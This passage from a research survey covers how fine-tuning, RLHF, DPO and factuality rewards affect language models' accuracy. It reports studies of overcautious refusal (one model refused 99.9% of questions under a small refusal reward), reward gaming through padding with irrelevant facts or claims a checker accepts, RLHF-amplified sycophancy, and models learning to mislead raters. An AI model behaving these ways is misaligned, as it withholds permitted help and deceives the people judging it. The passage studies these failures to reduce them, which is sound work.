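- no more than two of the five questions get any contradicting answer.

The test requires supporting answers to two questions because a single question might give its own answer away. It also allows some contradictions, since a vague question can have several correct answers. The stronger model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

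The rule is meant to remove even true statements if the base model gets them wrong. One response correctly said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The rule cut this claim because the base model answered 27% all ten times, which is roughly dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rule also makes mistakes. It removed a claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland–Lithuania in 1596, even though nine of the ten answers gave the right year, because three of them named the wrong city.

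Becker and colleagues applied the method to 3,467 examples from Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. The method kept 79% of the factual claims and turned 302 responses into refusals. They then compared it with other ways of preparing the same data for Qwen 3 4B. The table shows results for 500 biographies and 500 descriptions from WildHalu, a test that covers a wider range of subjects.

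| Training data | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Supported share | WildHalu: refusals | Supported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| Base model's own answers (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% |
| Low-confidence claims removed (UNIT-cut) | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% |
| Own answers, fact-checked (Evidence Rewrite) | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% |
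| Unrecalled claims removed (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest supported share, but UNIT-cut may offer a better trade-off. It removes claims that the base model gives a low probability, without asking any questions. Judging by the figures for biographies, UNIT-cut avoided about 2,900 unsupported claims and lost only 18 supported ones, while Recall Rewrite avoided about 7,000 but lost 2,500.

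Becker and colleagues also tested directly whether unknown claims cause the problem. They trained three models on the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals for each model. Only the factual claims kept in the answers differed. The results are for biographies.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
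| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The share of supported claims was almost the same whether half or none of the claims in the training answers were known, so a large minority of unknown claims may be enough to do most of the harm. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose training answers contained no unknown claims learned to refuse often. The other two training sets paired some unfamiliar subjects with refusals and others with confident answers. This suggests that fine-tuning teaches a model when to answer, in addition to any forgetting it causes. One flaw in the test is that answers with fewer known claims were also shorter, averaging 12.6 claims when none were known and 16.5 when all were.

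Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage also comes from refusal examples. When Becker and colleagues included only 100 of them, the model refused 66 biographies. Its supported share was 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's, and it made far fewer supported claims than UNIT-cut did. Too many refusals can also make a model less useful. In an instruction-following test, the main Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of the 30 asked for creative writing.

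Careful selection of fine-tuning data can compete with later training stages in some settings. After training with Recall Rewrite, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model had 82.7% of its claims supported on WildHalu. The official version, which went through SFT, DPO and training with verifiable rewards, reached 78.5%. On biographies, the official version did better (51.8% to 47.3%) and also made more supported claims. The two versions used different data, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of training works better.

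Developers can also keep doubtful facts in the text but weaken their effect on training. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) marks factual passages, gives each sentence a risk score, and discourages the model from becoming too confident in risky tokens. Compared with standard supervised fine-tuning, it raised the average score on three factual tests from 74.0% to 74.5% for one Qwen model and from 73.0% to 75.7% for a larger one. These tests gave the models reference passages, so they are a poor measure of recall from memory.

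### What should "validated" fine-tuning data mean?

Validating a dataset normally means checking whether its claims are true. For fine-tuning, developers also need to check whether the particular model can recall them. Both checks are necessary because a claim can be true but unfamiliar to the model, as the one about dark matter was. A common misconception, meanwhile, could easily pass Recall Rewrite, which never consults an outside source. Newman and colleagues' probe partly combines the two checks, since it uses the model's internal state but was trained on labels based on Wikipedia.

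Developers have to repeat the check against the model's knowledge for every base model. Starting from the same responses, Becker and colleagues removed 20.6% of factual claims for Qwen and 19.3% for Olmo. Using the stronger model cost about $44 for the Qwen version, so a million similar examples would cost roughly $13,000. A large developer can afford that, but longer answers with many connected facts would cost more and are harder to turn into good questions.

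"Known" facts should also include ones the model sometimes gets wrong, since Gekhman and colleagues got the best results from those. If the model should learn a true claim it doesn't know, developers can restate the claim in several ways during pretraining or use self-distillation to reduce the damage to facts it already knows. If the model doesn't need the claim, they can remove it or use the question as an example of when to say "I don't know".

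## What does learning from human preferences do to factual accuracy?

Learning from human preferences makes a model more factual only if the people who compare its answers notice false claims and mark them down, and they often don't. In one experiment, standard preference training made a model write longer and slightly less accurate biographies.

### From rankings to a trained model

OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked four to nine answers, most of them from the fine-tuned model, to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

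A reward model learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. Its loss for each comparison is

−log σ(reward of preferred answer − reward of rejected answer)

The loss is 0.69 if the two answers get equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred one scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase

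reward − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ its probability before this step)

The second term is the penalty for drift. It subtracts 2.3β when an answer becomes ten times as probable, so the answer's reward has to be high enough to offset that. The penalty limits how far training can exploit mistakes in the reward model. But it doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so it also makes the language model's existing errors harder to correct.

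| Step | How truth can enter | How it can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling answers | Some answers are more accurate than others | All the answers share an error |
| Ranking | Raters know or check the facts | Raters miss errors or put other qualities first |
| Fitting the reward model | It learns to recognise false claims | It learns easier signals, such as length |
| Reinforcement learning | True answers score higher and become more likely | False answers that score well become more likely |

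A ranking also applies to a whole answer rather than to each claim in it. Suppose answer A makes 20 true claims and 5 false ones, while answer B makes 10 true claims and 1 false one. If a rater prefers A for its detail, the reward model gets no indication that 5 of A's claims are false.

The reward model adds errors of its own. InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not in its training data. It had 6 billion parameters, while the largest model it scored had 175 billion, so it had presumably stored fewer facts to check answers against.

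### InstructGPT's gains in truthfulness

RLHF's main advantage over editing a corpus is that the model's own wrong answers, many of them nearly correct, become negative examples when raters reject them. Ranking the model's own answers also avoids teaching it unfamiliar facts.

On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. But the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to give that reply instead of confidently stating a falsehood.

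In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was more faithful to the text, but this doesn't show that it recalled facts better. Both comparisons are with GPT-3, so they combine the effects of the example answers and the rankings.

OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Truthfulness improved even though it was not the raters' main criterion during training. However, the training instruction also meant that answers that sounded helpful could rank highest despite their errors.

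### What raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much people's ratings depend on factual accuracy. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts, most of them from language models, from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked each text for ten types of error, and a regression estimated how much each type lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

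Raters may give factual errors little weight because they don't notice them. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true rates. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers.

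The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the models' cautious answers than in their normal ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. So raters may penalise a model for behaviour that makes it more accurate. The researchers' labels are not a perfectly neutral standard, but a general difference in strictness wouldn't explain why the two groups disagreed about whether the cautious answers had more errors or fewer.

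Ratings of quality and assertiveness were also strongly correlated (0.68), though this doesn't show which caused the other. If a reward model learns to give higher scores to an assured tone, reinforcement learning will make that tone more common whether or not the claims are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that RLHF raised people's approval of a model's answers but barely improved correctness, and that people made more mistakes in judging the answers after RLHF.

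### Why rewarding detail adds false claims

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how each stage of post-training affects factual precision. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, then applied DPO, a standard preference method. For the DPO stage, the fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions and graded how well each one followed the instruction. The preferences therefore came from a model rather than from people.

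The DPO loss, which *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) also uses, has the same form as the reward model's loss:

−log σ(β × log(p(preferred) ÷ p₀(preferred)) − β × log(p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected)))

Here p is an answer's current probability and p₀ is its probability before DPO. An answer's truth can affect the loss only through the choice of preference pairs.

The table shows results for biographies of 183 people, with claim counts averaged per biography. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answers over those of the model with standard SFT and DPO when both were given general instructions.

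| Model | Factual precision | Correct claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| Standard SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Standard SFT, DPO for factuality only | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
| Factuality-aware SFT, standard DPO | 46.3% | 24.0 | 28.7 | 50.4% |
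| Factuality-aware SFT and DPO (FLAME) | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 | 66.2% |

SFT lowered precision by 8.4 points, while DPO lowered it by 2.4. But DPO added 8.2 false claims to the average biography and only 3.5 correct ones, so about 70% of the added claims were false, compared with 56% of the claims before DPO. The biographies also became 22% longer.

One would expect this from a reward for detail. A model that has to write more runs out of facts it has learned well and adds less certain ones, which the judge doesn't check. All the models that Lin and colleagues compared wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of the actor Ji Sung, who appears often in text. The model with standard SFT and DPO also wrote a detailed biography of Marianne McAndrew, who appears rarely, but it contained many errors. The SFT and FLAME models wrote less about her.

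Standard DPO raised precision from 38.6% to 41.6% on 241 fact-seeking instructions from a general test, but lowered it from 54.4% to 52.9% on another set of 141 knowledge-heavy prompts.

Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own version of the model, did learn from human preferences. It had the highest win rate and by far the most false claims. This suggests that human feedback can have the same problem, but Meta also used different fine-tuning examples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

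### How FLAME separates facts from other requests

Lin and colleagues first ran a smaller experiment to find out which preference pairs help. With examples in its prompt, Llama 2 7B wrote biographies with a precision of 39.1%, which rose to 55.4% when it was also given retrieved documents. Training the model to prefer the biographies based on documents to the ones from memory cut precision to 23.5%. Precision rose to 41.6% when all the answers in the training pairs came from the model's own memory and a fact-checking program chose the better and worse ones.

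Lin and colleagues think the accurate biographies did harm because they contained facts the model didn't know, which can also cause harm in supervised fine-tuning. Another possible reason is that the preferred biographies all came from one source and the rejected ones from another, so the model may have learned to copy the preferred biographies' detailed style without having the facts to support it. In either case, it matters that the pairs come from the model's own answers, and feedback on another system's outputs may lack this advantage.

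FLAME uses the fine-tuned model to separate instructions that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig going to the moon. For SFT, it keeps the human answers to the non-factual requests but replaces the answers to the fact-seeking ones with text from the base model. To produce that text, FLAME prompts the base model with five similar instructions and their human answers, then has it generate ten answers of its own.

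For DPO, FLAME keeps the ordinary preference pairs and adds factuality pairs for fact-seeking instructions. A program checks the claims in each answer against retrieved text, and the answers with the largest and smallest shares of supported claims form a pair. FLAME discards the pair if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

Compared with standard SFT and DPO, FLAME raised biography precision by 5.6 points, with 6.5 fewer false claims and 1.3 more correct ones per biography. Most of this gain came from the change to SFT, since factuality-aware SFT followed by standard DPO reached 46.3% precision. The factuality pairs helped more on the 241 fact-seeking instructions, where they raised precision from 43.9% to 48.7%. Training on factuality pairs alone also made biographies more precise, but the win rate fell to 40.8%, so the ordinary pairs were still needed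 for helpfulness.

The gain from the SFT change may not extend to newer models. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, training Qwen 3 4B on its own answers gave slightly lower biography precision than training on human answers. In the published version of their work, Lin and colleagues note that none of their variants beat the base model's 53.1% precision on biographies, though the base model's answers were much shorter. FLAME gave about ten more correct claims per biography than the base model, but also 15 more false ones.

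### Agreement with users' mistakes

A preference for agreeable answers can also reduce accuracy by encouraging sycophancy, a tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that optimising answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. Consider a starting model that agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and otherwise corrects it. If agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0, then with β at 0.5 the ideal RLHF solution agrees 65% of the time. With the rewards reversed, it agrees only 3% of the time. If the starting model agrees only 0.1% of the time, rewarding agreement raises that to just 0.7% or so. RLHF is therefore most likely to cause sycophancy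 where the starting model is unsure.

Raters don't have to prefer agreement in most comparisons for the reward to be biased, and a majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a bias either. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, the average reward depends on the average log-odds of those choices. Say that raters prefer an agreeing answer to nine different corrections 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth correction to it 99% of the time. If the corrections are equally common, they still earn a higher reward on average, because the one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones. (With strong optimisation, though, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average.)

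Shapira and colleagues measured the bias in practice by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the answers with public reward models. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than those that corrected it.

They then sampled several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. This supports the proposed mechanism, because the same selection method moved answers towards or away from the truth depending on the reward.

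Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that reduces the reward for agreeing with a false belief by just enough to stop RLHF from making such agreement more common. They did not test the correction in training, and it needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement.

Human preferences favour flattery only in some cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of comparisons and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Correction was also rewarded on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, so developers may be able to target the harmful cases without giving up preference data altogether.

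### Evidence from newer models

Standard preference training still reduces factual accuracy in some newer open models. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2-7B and from 7.2% to 9.2% for Gemma-2-9B.

A version of DPO with an added margin for factuality reduced the hallucination rate in all seven models. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, with a slight loss of helpfulness. The damage to factuality therefore seems to come from what the preference pairs reward, and DPO can improve factuality if the training signal includes it.

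Longer answers can't fully explain the increase in errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked confident errors across post-training stages in open models. In the TÜLU 3 series, answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, yet SFT raised the rate of confident errors from 0.28% to 1.16%. Across Mistral and Llama models, DPO and training with verifiable rewards increased the number of these errors by up to 13.7 times.

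These figures count only confident errors, so they can rise even if a model makes no more errors overall. Post-training made the models' probabilities more concentrated, which is consistent with GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning. The increase under verifiable rewards suggests that human raters are not the only cause of overconfidence. These experiments don't establish how large the effects are in the leading commercial models, whose developers don't publish their preference data.

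### What should developers ask raters to judge?

Some of these problems start because it is unclear what raters are being asked. Coyne describes raters who supply evidence, raters who exercise authority on the public's behalf, and raters who extend the developers' judgement by answering as the developers would. InstructGPT mostly used raters in the last of these ways. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

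For questions of fact, Coyne recommends treating raters' judgements as evidence. Neither the developer's preference nor a vote by a representative group of the public can determine whether a medication dose is correct. Under the extension model, a rater who correctly disagrees with the developers looks like a bad rater. Developers who follow the evidence model should instead choose raters for their knowledge and ask them what is true, not what they prefer. Coyne also recommends collecting judgements about each quality separately, so that a rater's view of the tone doesn't decide the accuracy score.

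Adding raters helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If three raters judge a claim independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time. If a confident falsehood reduces each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that assertive errors could make raters more likely to be wrong than right, so raters who are supposed to supply evidence also need the time and sources to check it.

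## What do rewards for correct claims achieve, and how do they fail?

Developers can train a model on scores from a fact-checking program instead of human raters, and this makes a much larger share of the model's claims correct. But models rewarded only for the share of claims that are correct tend to give less complete or less relevant answers, and a reward for saying "I don't know" can lead a model to refuse questions it could answer.

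### Ranking answers with a fact-checking program

Human fact-checking is too slow to guide training, since professional checkers need about nine minutes for one biography. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) automated the checking. A model wrote several answers to each prompt, a program estimated each answer's truthfulness, and DPO trained the model on every pair of answers with different scores.

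They tried two ways to estimate truthfulness. The first, FActScore, checks claims against Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues later used it for some of their own factuality pairs. The second method needed no outside source. A program turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers in the largest matching group. If 14 answers give 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth and six give 1953, the score is 0.7.

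The second score depends on the question, not on the biography's claims, so a biography that gives 1953 also gets 0.7. Training on this score can therefore teach a model to write about subjects it is sure of, but not which of two answers is right. A widely shared misconception would also score well. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, with claim counts averaged per answer.

| Training | Biographies: correct claims | False claims | Precision | Medical answers: correct claims | False claims | Precision |
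|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.5 | 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 | 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) | 21.4 | 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 | 6.7 | 61.9% |
| DPO, ranked by confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 | 5.3 | 70.6% |
| DPO, ranked by Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 | 3.0 | 80.9% |

Compared with SFT, ranking by Wikipedia more than halved the number of false claims and increased the number of correct ones. Ranking by confidence made biographies more precise, partly by making them shorter. When Tian and colleagues applied the Wikipedia ranking to Llama 2 Chat, the gain was smaller. False claims per biography fell from 6.3 to 4.4, but correct ones also fell, from 21.4 to 20.0.

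These tests favour the Wikipedia ranking, because the same kind of score was used to choose the training pairs and to measure the results. The tests also covered only people and illnesses with Wikipedia pages, and only models with 7 billion parameters. The Wikipedia-ranked model was also less fluent. GPT-4 rated it more fluent than the SFT model in only 33% of comparisons, compared with 75% for the confidence-ranked model.

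DPO on whole answers also raises the probability of any false sentences in the preferred answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by checking each sentence, so the model learns only from the correct sentences in preferred answers and the false sentences in rejected ones.

### Why precision alone is a poor reward

DPO usually trains on pairs of answers that developers collect in advance. In online reinforcement learning, a program scores new answers that the model writes during training. Developers of reasoning models rely on this approach for maths and code. But on six tests of long factual answers, DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study led by Meta, suggests that R1 did worse because the usual rewards ignore factual accuracy, and tests a reward that includes it.

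The first obstacle was speed. VeriScore, a program that checks claims against Google search results, took about two minutes per answer. The researchers ran its steps in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable. The reward was

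reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

- F is the number of claims that the search results support.
- T is the total number of claims.
- W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.
- λ and μ set the weights for detail and relevance.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the total number of claims. Without the added 1, an answer with a single correct claim would earn the maximum score. With it, that answer earns 0.5, while 20 correct claims out of 20 earn 0.95. However, 30 correct claims out of 32 earn only 0.91, so the term still rewards leaving out less certain claims.

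The second term rewards detail, but a model can increase it by adding facts that nobody asked for. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The third term is meant to prevent this. The table shows averages over the six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

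| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

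The model trained for precision and detail looks best when judged only by its claims, with the highest precision and many more supported claims than before. But it also has the lowest win rate, because it filled its answers with true but less relevant statements. The researchers chose the version trained for precision and relevance as their main model, whose reward has no separate term for detail.

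DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Compared with DPO, online training therefore mainly made answers more helpful. Some of that benefit came from the relevance term, because the researchers had ranked the DPO pairs by precision alone. When the reward was also for precision alone, online training had a win rate of 43.5%.

Almost a third of the main model's claims were still unsupported. For biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, which left more than half of the claims unsupported. The researchers used VeriScore for both training and testing, though with different underlying models, and did not have people check the claims. Some of the gain could therefore come from the model learning to write claims that VeriScore accepts.

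### Rewarding answers for what they include

Counting claims doesn't show whether an answer covers the most important points. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, start from an ideal measure of an answer's value:

utility = α × recall + β × precision + γ × helpfulness

Recall here is the share of all relevant, correct facts that the answer includes. Nobody has a complete list of these facts, so the researchers approximate it with a checklist of facts that the base model can already produce. They prepare the checklist before reinforcement learning begins:

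1. The base model answers each question eight times.
2. A program splits the answers into claims and checks each one against Wikipedia.
3. Supported claims go on the checklist, except for duplicates and unimportant ones.
4. Supported and refuted claims together train a small model to estimate whether a claim is true.

During reinforcement learning, a program marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If an answer agrees with six of ten items, contradicts one and omits three, its recall is 6/10 and its precision is 6/7. The small model also scores the truth of every claim in the answer, because the checklist can't detect false statements on other subjects. The weights that worked best were a quarter each for recall and precision, and half for truth. With those weights, if the truth scores average 0.8, the factual part of the reward is 0.76.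 The full reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, format and length.

Scoring an answer this way takes about 2 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FActScore, because it needs no searches. Supervised fine-tuning can cause errors by training a model to state facts it never learned. The checklist avoids rewarding such statements, so the method is not meant to teach the model anything new.

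Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. LongWiki and LongFact test long answers, and recall on LongWiki measures the number of supported claims against a target of 32.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 53.2% | 47.3% | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
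| Truth estimate only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truth estimate | 61.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |

The truth estimate alone made the model cautious, while the checklist alone left it about as inaccurate as before. Together they improved precision without reducing recall.

In another comparison, which started from a model that had already gone through SFT, a simpler reward came close to the full method. Rewarding FActScore plus the number of claims gave 61.6% recall and 56.8% precision on LongWiki, compared with 66.3% and 59.7% for the full method. Rewarding FActScore alone gave 47.2% recall and 64.7% precision. Most of the improvement in recall therefore came from rewarding the model for making more claims, and a smaller part came from the checklist.

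*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists that don't depend on what the base model knows. Two leading commercial models each list the points a good answer should cover, and a third model merges the lists into a rubric of required and optional points. An answer gets up to 0.8 for required points and, if it covers all of them, up to 0.2 more for optional points. An answer that covers six of eight required points scores 0.6, regardless of how many optional points it covers.

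They combined this with a strict grounding reward, which is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 if even one does not. Support can come from a supplied document or, for questions without one, from general knowledge. The main version was

reward = 0.5 × grounding + 0.4 × rubric coverage + 0.1 × preference

where preference is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The last column is a win rate against a fixed competitor on creative writing, which was not part of the grounding tests.

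| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Grounding, detail and preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Grounding, rubric and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

The grounding reward alone nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers, but the answers covered less, and creative writing got worse. A second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, began giving much shorter answers within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers, but grounding-only training still cut the Llama model's factual sentences from 19.4 to 8.6. The combined reward improved grounding, rubric coverage and creative writing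 for both models, although the Llama model's factual sentences fell slightly, to 17.8.

These results are better evidence about faithfulness than about factual recall. The combined reward raised Qwen's share of fully grounded answers from about 44% to 58% when the test supplied a document, but the share fell from about 10% to zero when the model had to write biographies from memory. The measure is strict for long answers, since one unsupported sentence among 18 counts as a failure, but the result still gives no evidence that rubrics improve recall. The row with detail and preference is also not a fair test of the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, because it replaces precision with the all-or-nothing grounding score.

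### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests favour guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. Developers want high scores on these benchmarks, so they have little reason to train a model to admit uncertainty. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than declining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

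Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and subtract t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 90% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

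Suppose a model takes a 100-question test, with a 90% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of the other 50.

| | Answers everything | Declines the harder half |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 |
| Score without a penalty | 60 | 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −60 | 30 |

The right penalty for an error depends on how much harm it would do, which varies between uses. Stating the threshold partly avoids this problem, because a single model can adjust its answers to do well at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that suits one penalty will be too cautious or too bold for another. Kalai and colleagues want established tests, such as the coding benchmark SWE-bench, to adopt the rule, because a few separate hallucination tests would do little to change developers' incentives.

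The argument is about how a rational test-taker should respond to a scoring rule. Several research groups have since used similar rules as training rewards, but models often don't learn the behaviour the rules are meant to encourage.

### Refusal examples compared with rewards

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared supervised and reward-based ways to teach a model to abstain in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia for answers to questions that require several facts. For supervised fine-tuning, they added refusals written by a stronger model to the training examples. For reinforcement learning, they added questions that had no answer. They averaged the results over three tests.

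| Training | Refused | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no refusals | 0% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| SFT, 30% refusals | 10.7% | 50.5% | 38.8% |
| RL without SFT, no unanswerable questions | 0.5% | 47.2% | 52.3% |
| RL without SFT, 30% unanswerable | 52.2% | 30.5% | 17.3% |
| RL after SFT, 30% unanswerable | 1.8% | 55.7% | 42.5% |

With SFT, the refusal rate stayed between 10.7% and 13.1% whether refusals made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training examples. Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect. With 30% unanswerable questions, the model refused to answer more than half of the test questions and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy fell by about 17 points. SFT removed about three wrong answers for every correct answer lost, while reinforcement learning removed only two.

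In the last row, a model that had first learned to search through SFT hardly ever refused, despite the same share of unanswerable questions, so the difference is not simply between imitation and reward. This may be because the model rarely produced refusals, and GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears among the sampled answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving a fixed reward for refusing, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without earlier SFT, a refusal reward of just 0.05 led the model to refuse 99.9% of questions. Refusing is easy and always brings a small reward, whereas searching brings one only after the model has learned to do it well. After SFT, with a refusal reward of 0.2, the model refused 23.9% of questions and its accuracy was 48.8%.

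Varying the reward for refusing with the difficulty of the question worked better. Zhang and colleagues first measured p, the model's success rate on each training question, then set the basic reward for refusing to 1 − p^γ. With γ at 0.2, the reward for refusing a question the model gets right 30% of the time is 0.21, so trying is the better choice. If the success rate is only 5%, the reward for refusing is 0.45. Trying and refusing are equally good at a success rate of about 25%. A further adjustment lowers the reward for refusing if the model refuses too often during training and raises it if the model refuses too rarely.

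After SFT, the adaptive method reduced wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9%, while accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. The fixed reward of 0.2 removed about as many errors but lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. The adaptive method requires an extra pass over the training questions to estimate p. It could also lead a model to refuse more often on subjects that its training text covers poorly, such as minority cultures.

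### How a penalty for errors can lead to constant refusal

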